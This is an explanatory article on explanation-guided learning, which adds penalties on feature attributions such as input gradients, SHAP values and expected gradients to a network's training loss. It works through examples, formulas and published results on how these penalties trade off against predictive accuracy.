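# Training neural networks with constraints on their feature attributions, and what this does to predictive accuracy

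## Feature attributions and the penalized training loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters that predicts an output, such as a diagnosis or a house price, from a list of inputs, or features. A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for how much it contributed. Engineers mostly compute these numbers after training, to check what the network relies on. Some researchers also use them during training, by adding a penalty that grows when the attributions depart from a desired pattern, for example when the background of a photograph counts towards the label. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) surveys these methods under the name explanation-guided learning. The penalty gives training a second goal besides predicting well, and researchers disagree about how this affects accuracy.

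### Loss and accuracy

Training uses examples with known answers. A loss function scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse predictions, and the training loss is the average score over the training examples. An optimization algorithm computes how the training loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The part of the loss that measures prediction error is the task loss. It is usually the squared difference between prediction and truth for a numerical output, and the cross-entropy for a choice among classes. The cross-entropy for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class.

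A low training loss proves little by itself, because a flexible network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) therefore insist on separate test data that are not used for any decision about the model. Decisions such as the size of the network or the strength of a penalty should be made with a third set, the validation data. The test loss is the average loss on the test data, and test accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly.

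Networks are trained on cross-entropy instead of accuracy because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, which gives the optimizer no direction. A penalty can raise this loss a lot without lowering accuracy, or lower accuracy while barely raising the loss. Suppose a network in a two-class problem gives the right class a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01. If a penalty reduces that probability to 0.60, the loss rises about fiftyfold, to 0.51, but the answer is still correct. If the probability for another example falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.71, but the network makes a new mistake.

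### Input gradients and SHAP values

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the network's output with respect to each feature. It measures how fast the output would change if that feature rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used it as an explanation because it describes the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. It also takes little compute, since the software that trains networks already computes derivatives. However, the input gradient describes the network's behavior only very close to the input. Far from the boundary, where a small change in any feature leaves the network's confidence unchanged, the gradient can be close to zero even for a feature that determined the prediction.

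Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To compute their SHAP values, one starts from the output expected when no features are known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. The change usually depends on which features have already been revealed, so a feature's SHAP value is the average change in output from revealing it, taken over all possible orders.

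Suppose a model with two features outputs 10 when it is given neither, 14 when it is given only the first, 12 when it is given only the second, and 20 when it is given both. The features can be given to the model in two orders.

| Order of revealing | Change due to feature 1 | Change due to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
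| Average (SHAP value) | 6 | 4 |

The SHAP values are 6 and 4, which add up to 10, the difference between the starting output of 10 and the final output of 20. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, which is unrelated to test accuracy. The features also interact. Individually, they raise the output by 4 and 2, and the remaining 4 units appear only when the model is given both. SHAP splits those 4 units evenly between the features.

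With M features the calculation has the same form. Write v(S) for the output when the model knows only the features in the set S. The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with every added feature. At 30 features there are already more than a billion, so in practice people approximate, and a penalty on SHAP values needs an approximation that training can differentiate.

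SHAP values and input gradients measure different things, even in a linear model with independent features. In such a model, the gradient for a feature is its weight, whatever the input. The SHAP value is the weight times the feature's value minus its average, so a patient with exactly average blood pressure gets a SHAP value of zero for blood pressure, however large the weight.

Computing v(S) also requires a choice about how to fill in the missing features, because a network needs a value for every input. The values can be drawn from the whole dataset, or only from those that are likely given the known features. For a patient known to be very tall, the first procedure draws body weights from everyone and the second draws them from tall people. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two procedures agree in general only when the features are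 independent. They argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A network trained to satisfy a constraint on one kind of attribution may therefore still violate the same constraint on another.

### Adding the penalty

Nearly all the methods in this field minimize some version of

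total loss = task loss + λ × attribution penalty.

The attribution penalty grows as the attributions depart from the target structure, which is the pattern the designer wants, such as near-zero attribution inside a masked region, similar attributions for neighboring pixels, or most of the attribution on a few features. The penalty weight λ sets how much a departure counts relative to prediction error. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) presents the formula as a variation on ordinary regularization, which penalizes the size of the parameters. Penalizing the attributions instead constrains how the network uses its inputs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) still starts from the same two-term objective of prediction error plus the weighted attribution penalty.

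At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and training is ordinary. At a very large λ, training optimizes almost only the attributions, and the effect on predictions depends on how much the target structure restricts the network. If the target is a zero input gradient for every feature, the network that best satisfies it gives the same output for every input, which makes it useless. But a network can fully satisfy a target of zero gradient in one corner of an image and still use the rest of the image.

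Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, measured what happens between these extremes. His penalty targets interactions, like the 4 shared units in the example above, and he proves that it corresponds to the interaction part of a SHAP-style decomposition of the network. As he raised λ in steps from 0 to 300 on a dataset of about 20,000 Californian housing districts, the mean squared error on test data rose from 0.370 to 0.470. But at λ = 0.1, the network had already lost 91% of its interactions, and the error had risen by only 0.008.

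Values of λ can't be compared directly across experiments. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, because that brought their two loss terms to a similar size. Erion and colleagues searched between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹ for their image experiments. Di Cecco's penalty has the same units as his task loss, so values around 1 work across his datasets. A penalty described as "strong" in one paper can have a much smaller λ than a "weak" one in another, so the only fair way to compare penalties is by how far the attributions moved.

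### Constraining a network and explaining one

Computing attributions after training cannot affect accuracy, because the parameters are already fixed. Erion and colleagues note that earlier methods for smoothing noisy attribution maps also left the model's behavior unchanged, since they processed only the maps. A penalty on attributions during training changes the parameters, so the resulting network is a different function from the one ordinary training would have produced, and its accuracy can be lower or higher.

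People accept that risk for several reasons, the oldest being that they know some feature should not matter. Ross and colleagues recall a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma did predict lower risk in the hospital data, because patients with asthma had received better care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered those patients. Asthma was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in the setting where the model will be used. Penalizing the attribution of a known shortcut is a direct way to discourage its use.

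In other cases an expert can point to what *should* matter. Gao and colleagues give the example of radiologists outlining suspicious lesions on a scan, which gives a network more information than the diagnosis alone. Domain knowledge can also be less specific. Erion and colleagues used a network of gene relationships and asked only that related genes receive similar attributions. For predicting mortality from health data, they asked for sparsity, so that a few measurements receive most of the attribution. Other researchers want explanations that stay stable from one case to the next, since users have trouble trusting a model whose explanations keep changing.

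Any of this guidance may be wrong. Gao and colleagues warn that annotators miss relevant parts of an image or include irrelevant ones, and *Where Not to Learn* (2026) explicitly treats the human input as weak and possibly incomplete guidance. This is one reason to penalize the use of suspect features rather than delete them. With a moderate λ, the model can still depart from a bad annotation if doing so lowers the task loss enough.

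### What counts as an accuracy cost

The accuracy drop from a penalty is the test accuracy of a network trained without the penalty minus that of a network trained with it. Both networks have the same architecture and training data and are tuned equally carefully, and ideally each accuracy is an average over several random starting points. A negative drop means that accuracy improved. When the network predicts a number, the increase in test error replaces the drop in accuracy.

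Each part of the definition can change the result. Di Cecco's sweep used a network with one hidden layer, and the largest penalty raised that network's error by 0.10 compared with λ = 0. His unpenalized network with two hidden layers had an error of 0.284. If he had used it as the baseline, the apparent increase in error would have been nearly twice as large, and much of it would have come from having one fewer hidden layer. Random starting points also matter, especially on small datasets. On a dataset about concrete strength, he first saw a clear improvement with three starting points, but most of it disappeared with ten.

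The rule for choosing λ deserves as much suspicion. Erion and colleagues first tuned their image classifiers without the penalty, then looked for the λ that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping test accuracy within 10% of that baseline. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, a loss the rule allowed in advance. A rule that allowed a loss of only 1% still gave them some of the robustness to image noise they wanted. Both rules use the test data to choose λ, which Duarte and colleagues advise against. Choosing λ for accuracy alone errs in the opposite direction. When Di Cecco did this on the housing data, the search settled on a λ of about 0.06 and recovered most of the lost accuracy by largely giving up the constraint. A small loss of accuracy means little if the constraint had almost no effect, so any figure for the loss should be reported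 with a measure of how closely the attributions came to match the target.

The measured effect of a penalty on accuracy also depends on the test data. Ross and colleagues added a gray square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. A penalty that stops a network from using the square would look harmful on test images where the shade still revealed the digit and very helpful on images where it was random. Dembinsky and colleagues report both kinds of test for this reason. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, likewise found that the effect of training with masks depended on how much the test data differed from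 the training data.

The literature offers support for three views of how constraints on attributions affect accuracy. The first is that they lower it, because they rule out some of the networks that predict best. The second is that they leave it unchanged or even raise it, because they keep the network from fitting noise and shortcuts. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, reports such gains from penalties that encourage sparse and stable SHAP values, though his framework started with tree-based models rather than neural networks. The third is that the penalty changes the explanation more than the model. In experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, penalties on attributions increased the average share of attribution on the relevant object by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

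## How the penalty is computed and trained

Most attributions that researchers use in training are derivatives of the network's output. Lowering an attribution penalty therefore usually requires differentiating those derivatives with respect to the network's parameters. This extra step slows training and limits which attributions are practical.

### One training step

A network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Running an example through all the layers is called the forward pass. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. Ordinary training uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Continuing one step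 further, to the inputs, also gives the input gradient.

With an attribution penalty, a training step runs as follows.

1. The forward pass gives the prediction and the task loss.
2. A backward pass gives the attributions.
3. The software computes the penalty from the attributions and adds λ times the penalty to the task loss.
4. A second round of backpropagation differentiates this total with respect to every weight. The weights took part in both the forward pass and the calculation of the attributions, so the software has to work back through both.
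5. The optimizer changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Drucker and Le Cun introduced this procedure in 1992 as double backpropagation. They penalized the gradient of the loss with respect to all the inputs to improve performance on new examples rather than explanations. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, obtained nearly the same formula as a special case of a penalty on explanations.

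A network with one input x, one ReLU unit with weight w₁, and an output weight w₂ shows how the penalty changes the weights. While the unit is active, the output is w₂w₁x and the input gradient is w₁w₂. With x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the output is 3 and the input gradient is 1.5. If the penalty is the squared input gradient, it equals 2.25, and its derivatives are 1.5 with respect to w₁ and 9 with respect to w₂. If the correct answer is 3, the task loss is already at its minimum and doesn't affect this step. With a penalty coefficient λ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the weights fall to 2.985 and 0.41, and the output drops to about 2.45. In the next step, the task loss pushes the output back up.

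With a single feature, training can only trade the two terms off against each other. A network with several features can instead rely less on the penalized feature and more on another that carries the same information, in which case it may lose no accuracy.

### Time and memory

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes double backpropagation as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, consisting of the forward pass followed by the backward pass. The paper counts the large linear operations, which take most of the time in most networks. Ordinary training of a network with L layers needs 2L − 1 of them. A penalty on the gradient of the task loss raises the total to 4L − 1, and a penalty on some other gradient generally raises it to 5L − 2, because training can reuse fewer intermediate results. For 16 layers, the totals are 31, 63 and 78, so a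 training step with a penalty takes roughly two to two and a half times as long.

The amount of computation rises steeply if the penalty treats the gradient of each class output separately. With ten classes and 16 layers, the penalty alone takes 486 operations. For ReLU networks, Etmann reduced this to 351 by sharing work between the classes.

Memory use also grows, since the software must store the intermediate results of both passes until the second round has used them. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes attributions without derivatives. Its method finds important regions by giving the network partly hidden images and recording how the output changes. A penalty on those outputs needs only ordinary backpropagation, though the network has to process many such images.

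*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes another way to avoid double backpropagation, which estimates the size of the gradient from the loss at two nearby points. One backward pass finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The software then holds that direction fixed, compares the loss at the input with the loss a small step away in that direction, and backpropagates through the difference. This takes two ordinary passes and was considerably more efficient than double backpropagation for large networks. The same method can work with a mask if the step changes only the masked features.

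A penalty on input gradients can train the weights of a ReLU network, even though the network is made of linear pieces. The input gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, but Etmann shows that it changes with the weights, as w₁w₂ does in the example above, so the optimizer has a direction to follow. Within a piece, however, the gradient does not change with the biases. A penalty on the gradients of the raw class scores therefore provides no signal for adjusting a bias, even if a small adjustment would switch off a unit that responds to an unwanted feature. The jumps matter less in practice, because averaging over a batch of examples smooths them out.

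### The loss of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez

The 2017 method of Ross and colleagues applies double backpropagation to selected features. Their loss has three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here n runs over the examples, k over the classes, d over the features and i over the network's parameters θ. The label yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network assigns to that class.

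The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct answer. The second is the attribution penalty. Its mask A is 1 for each feature that an annotator has marked as irrelevant in a given example, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the gradients by A removes those for unmarked features, and squaring makes the penalty grow with a gradient's size regardless of its sign. The third term is an ordinary penalty on large parameters, with λ₂ set to 0.0001.

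An example without annotations has a row of zeros in the mask, so it adds nothing to the second term. A mask of all ones penalizes every gradient, much as Drucker and Le Cun did. Because each example has its own row, the mask can mark a feature as irrelevant in one image but not in another.

The penalty shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features, which should be zero everywhere, and does not penalize those of relevant features. Ross and colleagues considered the reverse, requiring large gradients for relevant features. They rejected it because these gradients often should be small when the input is far from the decision boundary, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

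The penalty uses the gradient of the log-probabilities, summed over classes, because this worked best in practice. A two-class network shows a likely reason. Let p be the probability of one class and g the gradient of its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), with respect to some feature. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)g, while the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2p)g. At p = 0.99, the first is only about 0.01g, but the second has a size of 0.98g. A penalty on the gradient of the probability would therefore hardly affect confident predictions, even if they depended entirely on the masked feature. The summed gradient is zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty misses any dependence on the feature there.

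Ross and colleagues tested how many masks the method needs, using small artificial images that two rules classified equally well, one based on the corner pixels and the other on pixels in the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. Masking the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included annotated examples, 50 were enough. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

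Ross warns that choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy can fail if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, since a network that uses the shortcut will then score well. He recommends raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In his test, being off by a factor of ten made no significant difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the network did no better than random guessing.

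### From gradients to expected gradients

Logarithms help when the final probability is close to 0 or 1, but a network can also saturate in its inner layers, where the response to a feature flattens out. Suppose the output is f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 with a feature x and then stays at 1. At x = 4 the input gradient is zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x fell to zero. A penalty on the gradient at x = 4 is already zero, so it does nothing to stop the network from using the feature. Erion and colleagues argue that this is why gradient penalties often change the decision boundary near the training examples without changing what the network relies on.

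Integrated gradients, an earlier attribution method, deals with saturation by looking at the whole path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α is the fraction of the straight line covered so far. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the first factor is how far feature i moves. In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first quarter of the line and 0 over the rest, so its average is 0.25. Multiplying by the distance of 4 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

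The result depends on the reference. Many users choose a black image, but then any black pixel in the actual image has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets zero attribution, even if it is part of a black cat. Computing the integral also takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example, and Erion and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

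Their alternative, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over references drawn from the training data D. An integral over α is the same as an average over values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so both averages fit into a single expectation:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ], with x′ drawn from D and α from U(0, 1).

To estimate the attribution, one draws a reference from the training inputs and a value of α, computes the gradient at the point they define, and multiplies it by the distance from the reference to the input. Suppose that in the example half of the training inputs are 0 and half are 4. A single draw then gives 4 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.5. This equals the model's output for the input being explained, which is 1, minus its average output over the training inputs, which is 0.5.

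One draw therefore gives a very noisy estimate of an attribution, but the errors average out over many training steps, as they do for the small random batches used in ordinary training. Erion and colleagues rely on this effect and use one reference per example, so each step needs only one additional gradient calculation. They found that attributions stabilize after 100 to 200 references, and an epoch, a full pass through the data, supplies tens of thousands because every training example serves as a reference. The method shifts the current batch by one position to pair each example with its neighbor, so it loads no extra data for the references.

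The averaging argument holds exactly for the attributions, but a penalty usually squares them or takes their absolute values, and the average of a square is larger than the square of an average. In the example, the squared attribution is 0.25, while the square of a single draw averages 2. Training with one reference therefore also penalizes variation along the path. This extra penalty has the intended effect when the target is zero attribution, but may not for other targets. The support for using a single reference thus comes mainly from the image experiments. Erion and colleagues used 10 references for their gene data and 100 for their mortality data.

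A paper on a method called contextual decomposition had reported that expected gradients was too slow and used too much memory to train on a set of skin cancer images. Erion and colleagues reran the comparison on the full network and found that expected gradients nearly matched the 2017 gradient penalty in speed and memory use. They attributed the earlier result to errors in that paper's version of their method.

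### Target structures

Once the attributions φ are available, the penalty can be almost any differentiable function of them. The most direct choice compares them with a mask M:

penalty = Σᵢ |φᵢ − Mᵢ|.

Here Mᵢ is 1 for relevant features and 0 for irrelevant ones, the opposite of the 2017 loss. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) lists this distance and binary cross-entropy as typical options. Unlike the 2017 loss, both also require high attribution inside the relevant region, so they only make sense if the attributions have a fixed scale, such as a heat map from 0 to 1. *Where Not to Learn* acknowledges that even a perfect match would not prove that the prediction causally depends on the region.

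A fixed target vector a replaces the ones and zeros with graded values, for example with the penalty

penalty = Σᵢ (φᵢ − aᵢ)².

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) aligns a small language model's integrated gradients with word-level scores from an outside source during training. Both are normalized first, so the scores constrain each word's share of the attribution but not the total.

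Masks and target vectors usually require information about each example. Other targets describe only how attributions should relate to one another. For images, Erion and colleagues asked for smoothness between neighboring pixels:

penalty = Σᵢ,ⱼ |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|,

where i and j are a pixel's row and column. Because the differences are not squared, one jump of 10 costs the same as ten jumps of 1, so the penalty tolerates a sharp edge around an object. It also has a loophole. Dividing all the class scores by ten makes their attributions ten times smaller, and with them the penalty, while the predicted classes stay the same. To close it, Erion and colleagues first divide each attribution map by its standard deviation.

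For gene data, they replaced the grid of pixels with a graph in which Wᵢⱼ measures how closely genes i and j are related:

penalty = Σᵢ,ⱼ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)².

The symbol φ̄ᵢ denotes the average absolute attribution of gene i over all examples. The penalty therefore constrains how much the network uses a gene overall, so two related genes can still have very different attributions for one patient. The penalty was applied only after ordinary training, in five more epochs that alternated between lowering the task loss and lowering the penalty.

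If the aim is to concentrate attribution on a few features, the obvious penalty is the sum of absolute attributions, known as the L1 penalty. But it also rewards making everything small. Compare the attributions (10, 0, 0, 0) with (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25). The L1 penalty is 10 for the first and 5 for the second, so it favors the network that spreads its attribution evenly. Erion and colleagues instead used the Gini coefficient G, a measure best known from studies of income inequality:

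G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2p Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ), with penalty = −2G,

where p is the number of features. The minus sign means that a lower penalty corresponds to more inequality.

If four features have average attributions of 6, 3, 1 and 0, the differences between the six pairs are 3, 5, 6, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 40. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 10 = 80, so G is 0.5 and the penalty is −1. Moving one unit from the second feature to the first gives 7, 2, 1 and 0, which raises G to 0.55. G is 0 when all attributions are equal and reaches 0.75, the maximum for four features, when one feature has all the attribution. Halving all four attributions leaves G unchanged, so the network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking them all by the same factor.

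Stability is another target that needs no annotation. When a photograph is flipped, its label should stay the same and its attributions should flip with it. For any such change t, Jiao and colleagues write the penalty as a distance between φ(t(x)), the attributions for the changed image, and t(φ(x)), the original attributions with the same change applied. Saadallah similarly uses penalties to encourage sparse and stable SHAP values.

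### Soft penalties, hard constraints and built-in constraints

All these penalties are soft, so the network may violate the target structure if this lowers the task loss enough. Suppose a model has a single weight w, a task loss of (w − 1)² and a weighted penalty of λw². The total loss is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.1 for λ = 9 and 0.001 for λ = 999. As λ grows, the weight approaches zero but never reaches it, while the task loss rises from 0.25 to 0.81 and then to almost 1.

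A hard constraint requires the violation to be zero, or below a fixed limit, and training minimizes the task loss only among networks that comply. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard approach, which treats λ as an unknown and looks for the value that enforces the constraint. This approach still measures violations only on the training examples, and the network may behave differently on other inputs.

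The third option is to use an architecture that cannot violate the constraint. A network without an input for asthma cannot use asthma status directly, though other features may still reveal who has asthma. A network that computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results has no interactions between features, whatever its weights.

On small artificial datasets, Barbiero and colleagues compared an unconstrained network, one with a penalty and one with a built-in constraint. In one test, the output was allowed to change only when a given concept changed. A concept is a property that people understand, such as roundness, which the network computes from its inputs. This rule constrains the input gradients, since the gradient of the output must point along the gradient of the concept. After about 1,000 epochs, the penalized network complied at the point where they applied the penalty,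 but not across the rest of the input space. The network with the built-in constraint complied everywhere. The penalty was at a disadvantage in this test, because they applied it at only one point and trained on just four examples. The test shows that compliance can remain local, but not how far it spreads when a penalty covers thousands of examples.

Building a constraint into the model can also greatly reduce accuracy if the constraint is too strict. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories and measured their perplexity, a version of the cross-entropy loss that is lower for better predictions. A model that had to predict the next word from 623 concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an unconstrained model. Adding a second path that bypassed the concepts closed most of the gap, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability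 is an artifact of model design. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, partly because their best model had 6.0 million parameters, compared with 4.2 million for the unconstrained one. Most of the recovered accuracy also came from the second path, which the constraint did not cover. When they switched that path off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the model that used only concepts.

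## The view that enforcing explanations costs accuracy

The argument that enforcing explanations reduces accuracy starts with ordinary training, which already looks for the parameters that best fit the training data. A penalty that has any effect moves the network to different parameters, which cannot fit that data better and usually fit it worse. If the penalized features also contain information that no other feature has, the network will predict new data of the same kind less accurately too.

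### Why the training loss cannot fall

Let T be the task loss on the training data and P the attribution penalty. Take two penalty weights, λ₁ and a larger λ₂, and suppose that training finds the exact minimum of the total loss T + λP for each. Call the results T₁ and P₁ for the network trained with λ₁, and T₂ and P₂ for the network trained with λ₂. Each network is the best possible one at its own weight, so

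T₁ + λ₁P₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁P₂,

T₂ + λ₂P₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂P₁.

Adding the two inequalities removes T₁ and T₂ and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0.

Because λ₂ is larger than λ₁, P₂ cannot be larger than P₁. Rearranging the first inequality gives T₂ − T₁ ≥ λ₁(P₁ − P₂). The right-hand side is at least zero, so T₂ cannot be smaller than T₁. Raising λ therefore never raises the penalty or lowers the task loss.

The proof holds for any network, attribution method and target structure. The same inequalities also put bounds on the price:

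λ₁(P₁ − P₂) ≤ T₂ − T₁ ≤ λ₂(P₁ − P₂).

As λ rises from λ₁ to λ₂, each unit reduction in the penalty adds between λ₁ and λ₂ units of task loss. This increase per unit is close to zero near λ = 0 and grows with λ, so removing the last departures from the target adds the most loss per unit. For example, if an ordinary network has a penalty of 2, training with λ = 0.01 can raise its task loss by at most 0.02. Di Cecco's additivity penalty followed this pattern, removing 91% of the interactions before the error rose much.

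### Why test accuracy can still rise

The proof covers only the loss on the training data. A penalty that reduces overfitting can still improve predictions on new examples. Whether it does depends on the balance between approximation error, which a constraint can increase but not reduce, and estimation error, which it can reduce. Accuracy also does not always change in step with the loss.

Training rarely finds an exact minimum. It starts from random parameters and stops after a set number of steps, so a run with a penalty can end at a lower task loss than a run without one. Stopping early can also make a penalty look more harmful than it is. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes a network that learns to produce approximate SHAP values along with its predictions, with a weight β on the errors in those values. In tests on six datasets, training generally took longer to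 converge as β grew. That penalty targets accurate SHAP values rather than a chosen pattern, but if other attribution penalties slow training in the same way, an experiment that gives every λ the same number of steps will blame the constraint for some accuracy loss that comes from unfinished training.

In a recent study, a gradient penalty raised accuracy rather than lowering it, but most of the gain came from comparing the penalized networks with ordinary ones that had a poor learning rate. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained classifiers from scratch on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes. Penalizing the squared input gradient raised validation accuracy from 77% to 84% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and from 67% to 74% for ViT-B/16, a transformer for images. Without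 the penalty, but with larger learning rates, which make the optimizer take bigger steps, the same networks reached 83% and 73%. The penalized networks were therefore only one percentage point more accurate than the better-tuned ones, with reported spreads of one to three points.

### What overlapping features do to the cost

A linear model shows how much of the cost is unavoidable. Suppose the outcome is

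y = b·x₁ + x₂ + noise,

where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the designer wants it to rely less on the second feature. If missing features take values from the whole dataset, the SHAP value of the second feature is w₂x₂, and its mean square is w₂². With plenty of data, training minimizes

E[(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)²] + λw₂².

For any fixed w₂, the best choice of w₁ is b + ρ(1 − w₂). The model adds weight to the first feature to make up for what it loses from the second. It cannot recover the part of x₂ that x₁ fails to predict, which has variance 1 − ρ², so the error in excess of the noise is (1 − ρ²)(1 − w₂)². Adding the penalty λw₂² and setting the derivative to zero gives

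w₂ = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + λ),

excess error = (1 − ρ²) × (λ / (1 − ρ² + λ))².

| λ | w₂ if ρ = 0 | Excess error if ρ = 0 | w₂ if ρ = 0.9 | Excess error if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.66 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| very large | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

The constraint increases error less when the features are redundant. At λ = 1, the model with uncorrelated features has almost twice the excess error of the model with correlated features, even though it satisfies the constraint less closely. With a very large λ, the model loses all of the second feature's benefit if ρ = 0, but only 19% of it if ρ = 0.9.

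At λ = 0.1 the order is reversed, and the correlated model has the larger excess error. However, its weight on the second feature falls by a third, compared with only a tenth in the uncorrelated model, so the two models don't comply with the constraint equally. Reducing w₂ to 0.5 requires λ = 1 in the uncorrelated model and produces an excess error of 0.25. In the correlated model, the same reduction requires λ = 0.19 and produces an excess error of 0.05. For any given reduction in w₂, the excess error is proportional to 1 − ρ².

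Removing a correlated feature adds less error if the model is then retrained. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. The best model has coefficients of 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight, and a mean squared error of 0.25. Deleting the weight term and keeping the same height coefficient raises the error to 1.13. The best single-feature model, which uses height with a new coefficient, has an error of only 0.42. This increase of 0.17 matches the formula above, since 0.94² × 0.19 is 0.17. An attribution penalty has the same advantage over deleting a feature from a finished model, because the rest of the network can adjust during training.

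Real data often contain several features that can substitute for one another. Ross and colleagues looked for such features by training a network, masking the features with the largest gradients, and training another network that had to avoid them. In their artificial images with two valid rules, the first network used one rule and the second used the other. The third had to avoid both and did no better than guessing. In newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from round to round while training accuracy mostly stayed high, although test accuracy was unstable. Each further constraint can thus reduce accuracy only slightly for a while, until the substitutes run out and accuracy drops sharply.

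A substitute rule can also be harder to learn. In the artificial images, a mask on the corner pixels lowered accuracy when the training set was small, and the drop disappeared only with more data. Ross and colleagues suggest this is because the corner rule can be satisfied in 4 ways and the top-row rule in 24. Masks that directed the network towards the easier rule improved accuracy on small datasets.

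In the linear example, the correlation is also the same in use as in training. If it changes or reverses, the penalty can affect accuracy very differently.

In photographs, the information that a penalty removes is often context. For example, a bicycle is more likely to be in a picture if there is a person in it. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained networks on two standard photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, with penalties that moved attribution into boxes around the objects. They found an overall trade-off between attribution inside the boxes and classification performance. Their explanation is that the training and test images are similar, so the background still helps on the test images and a network that must ignore it has a harder task.

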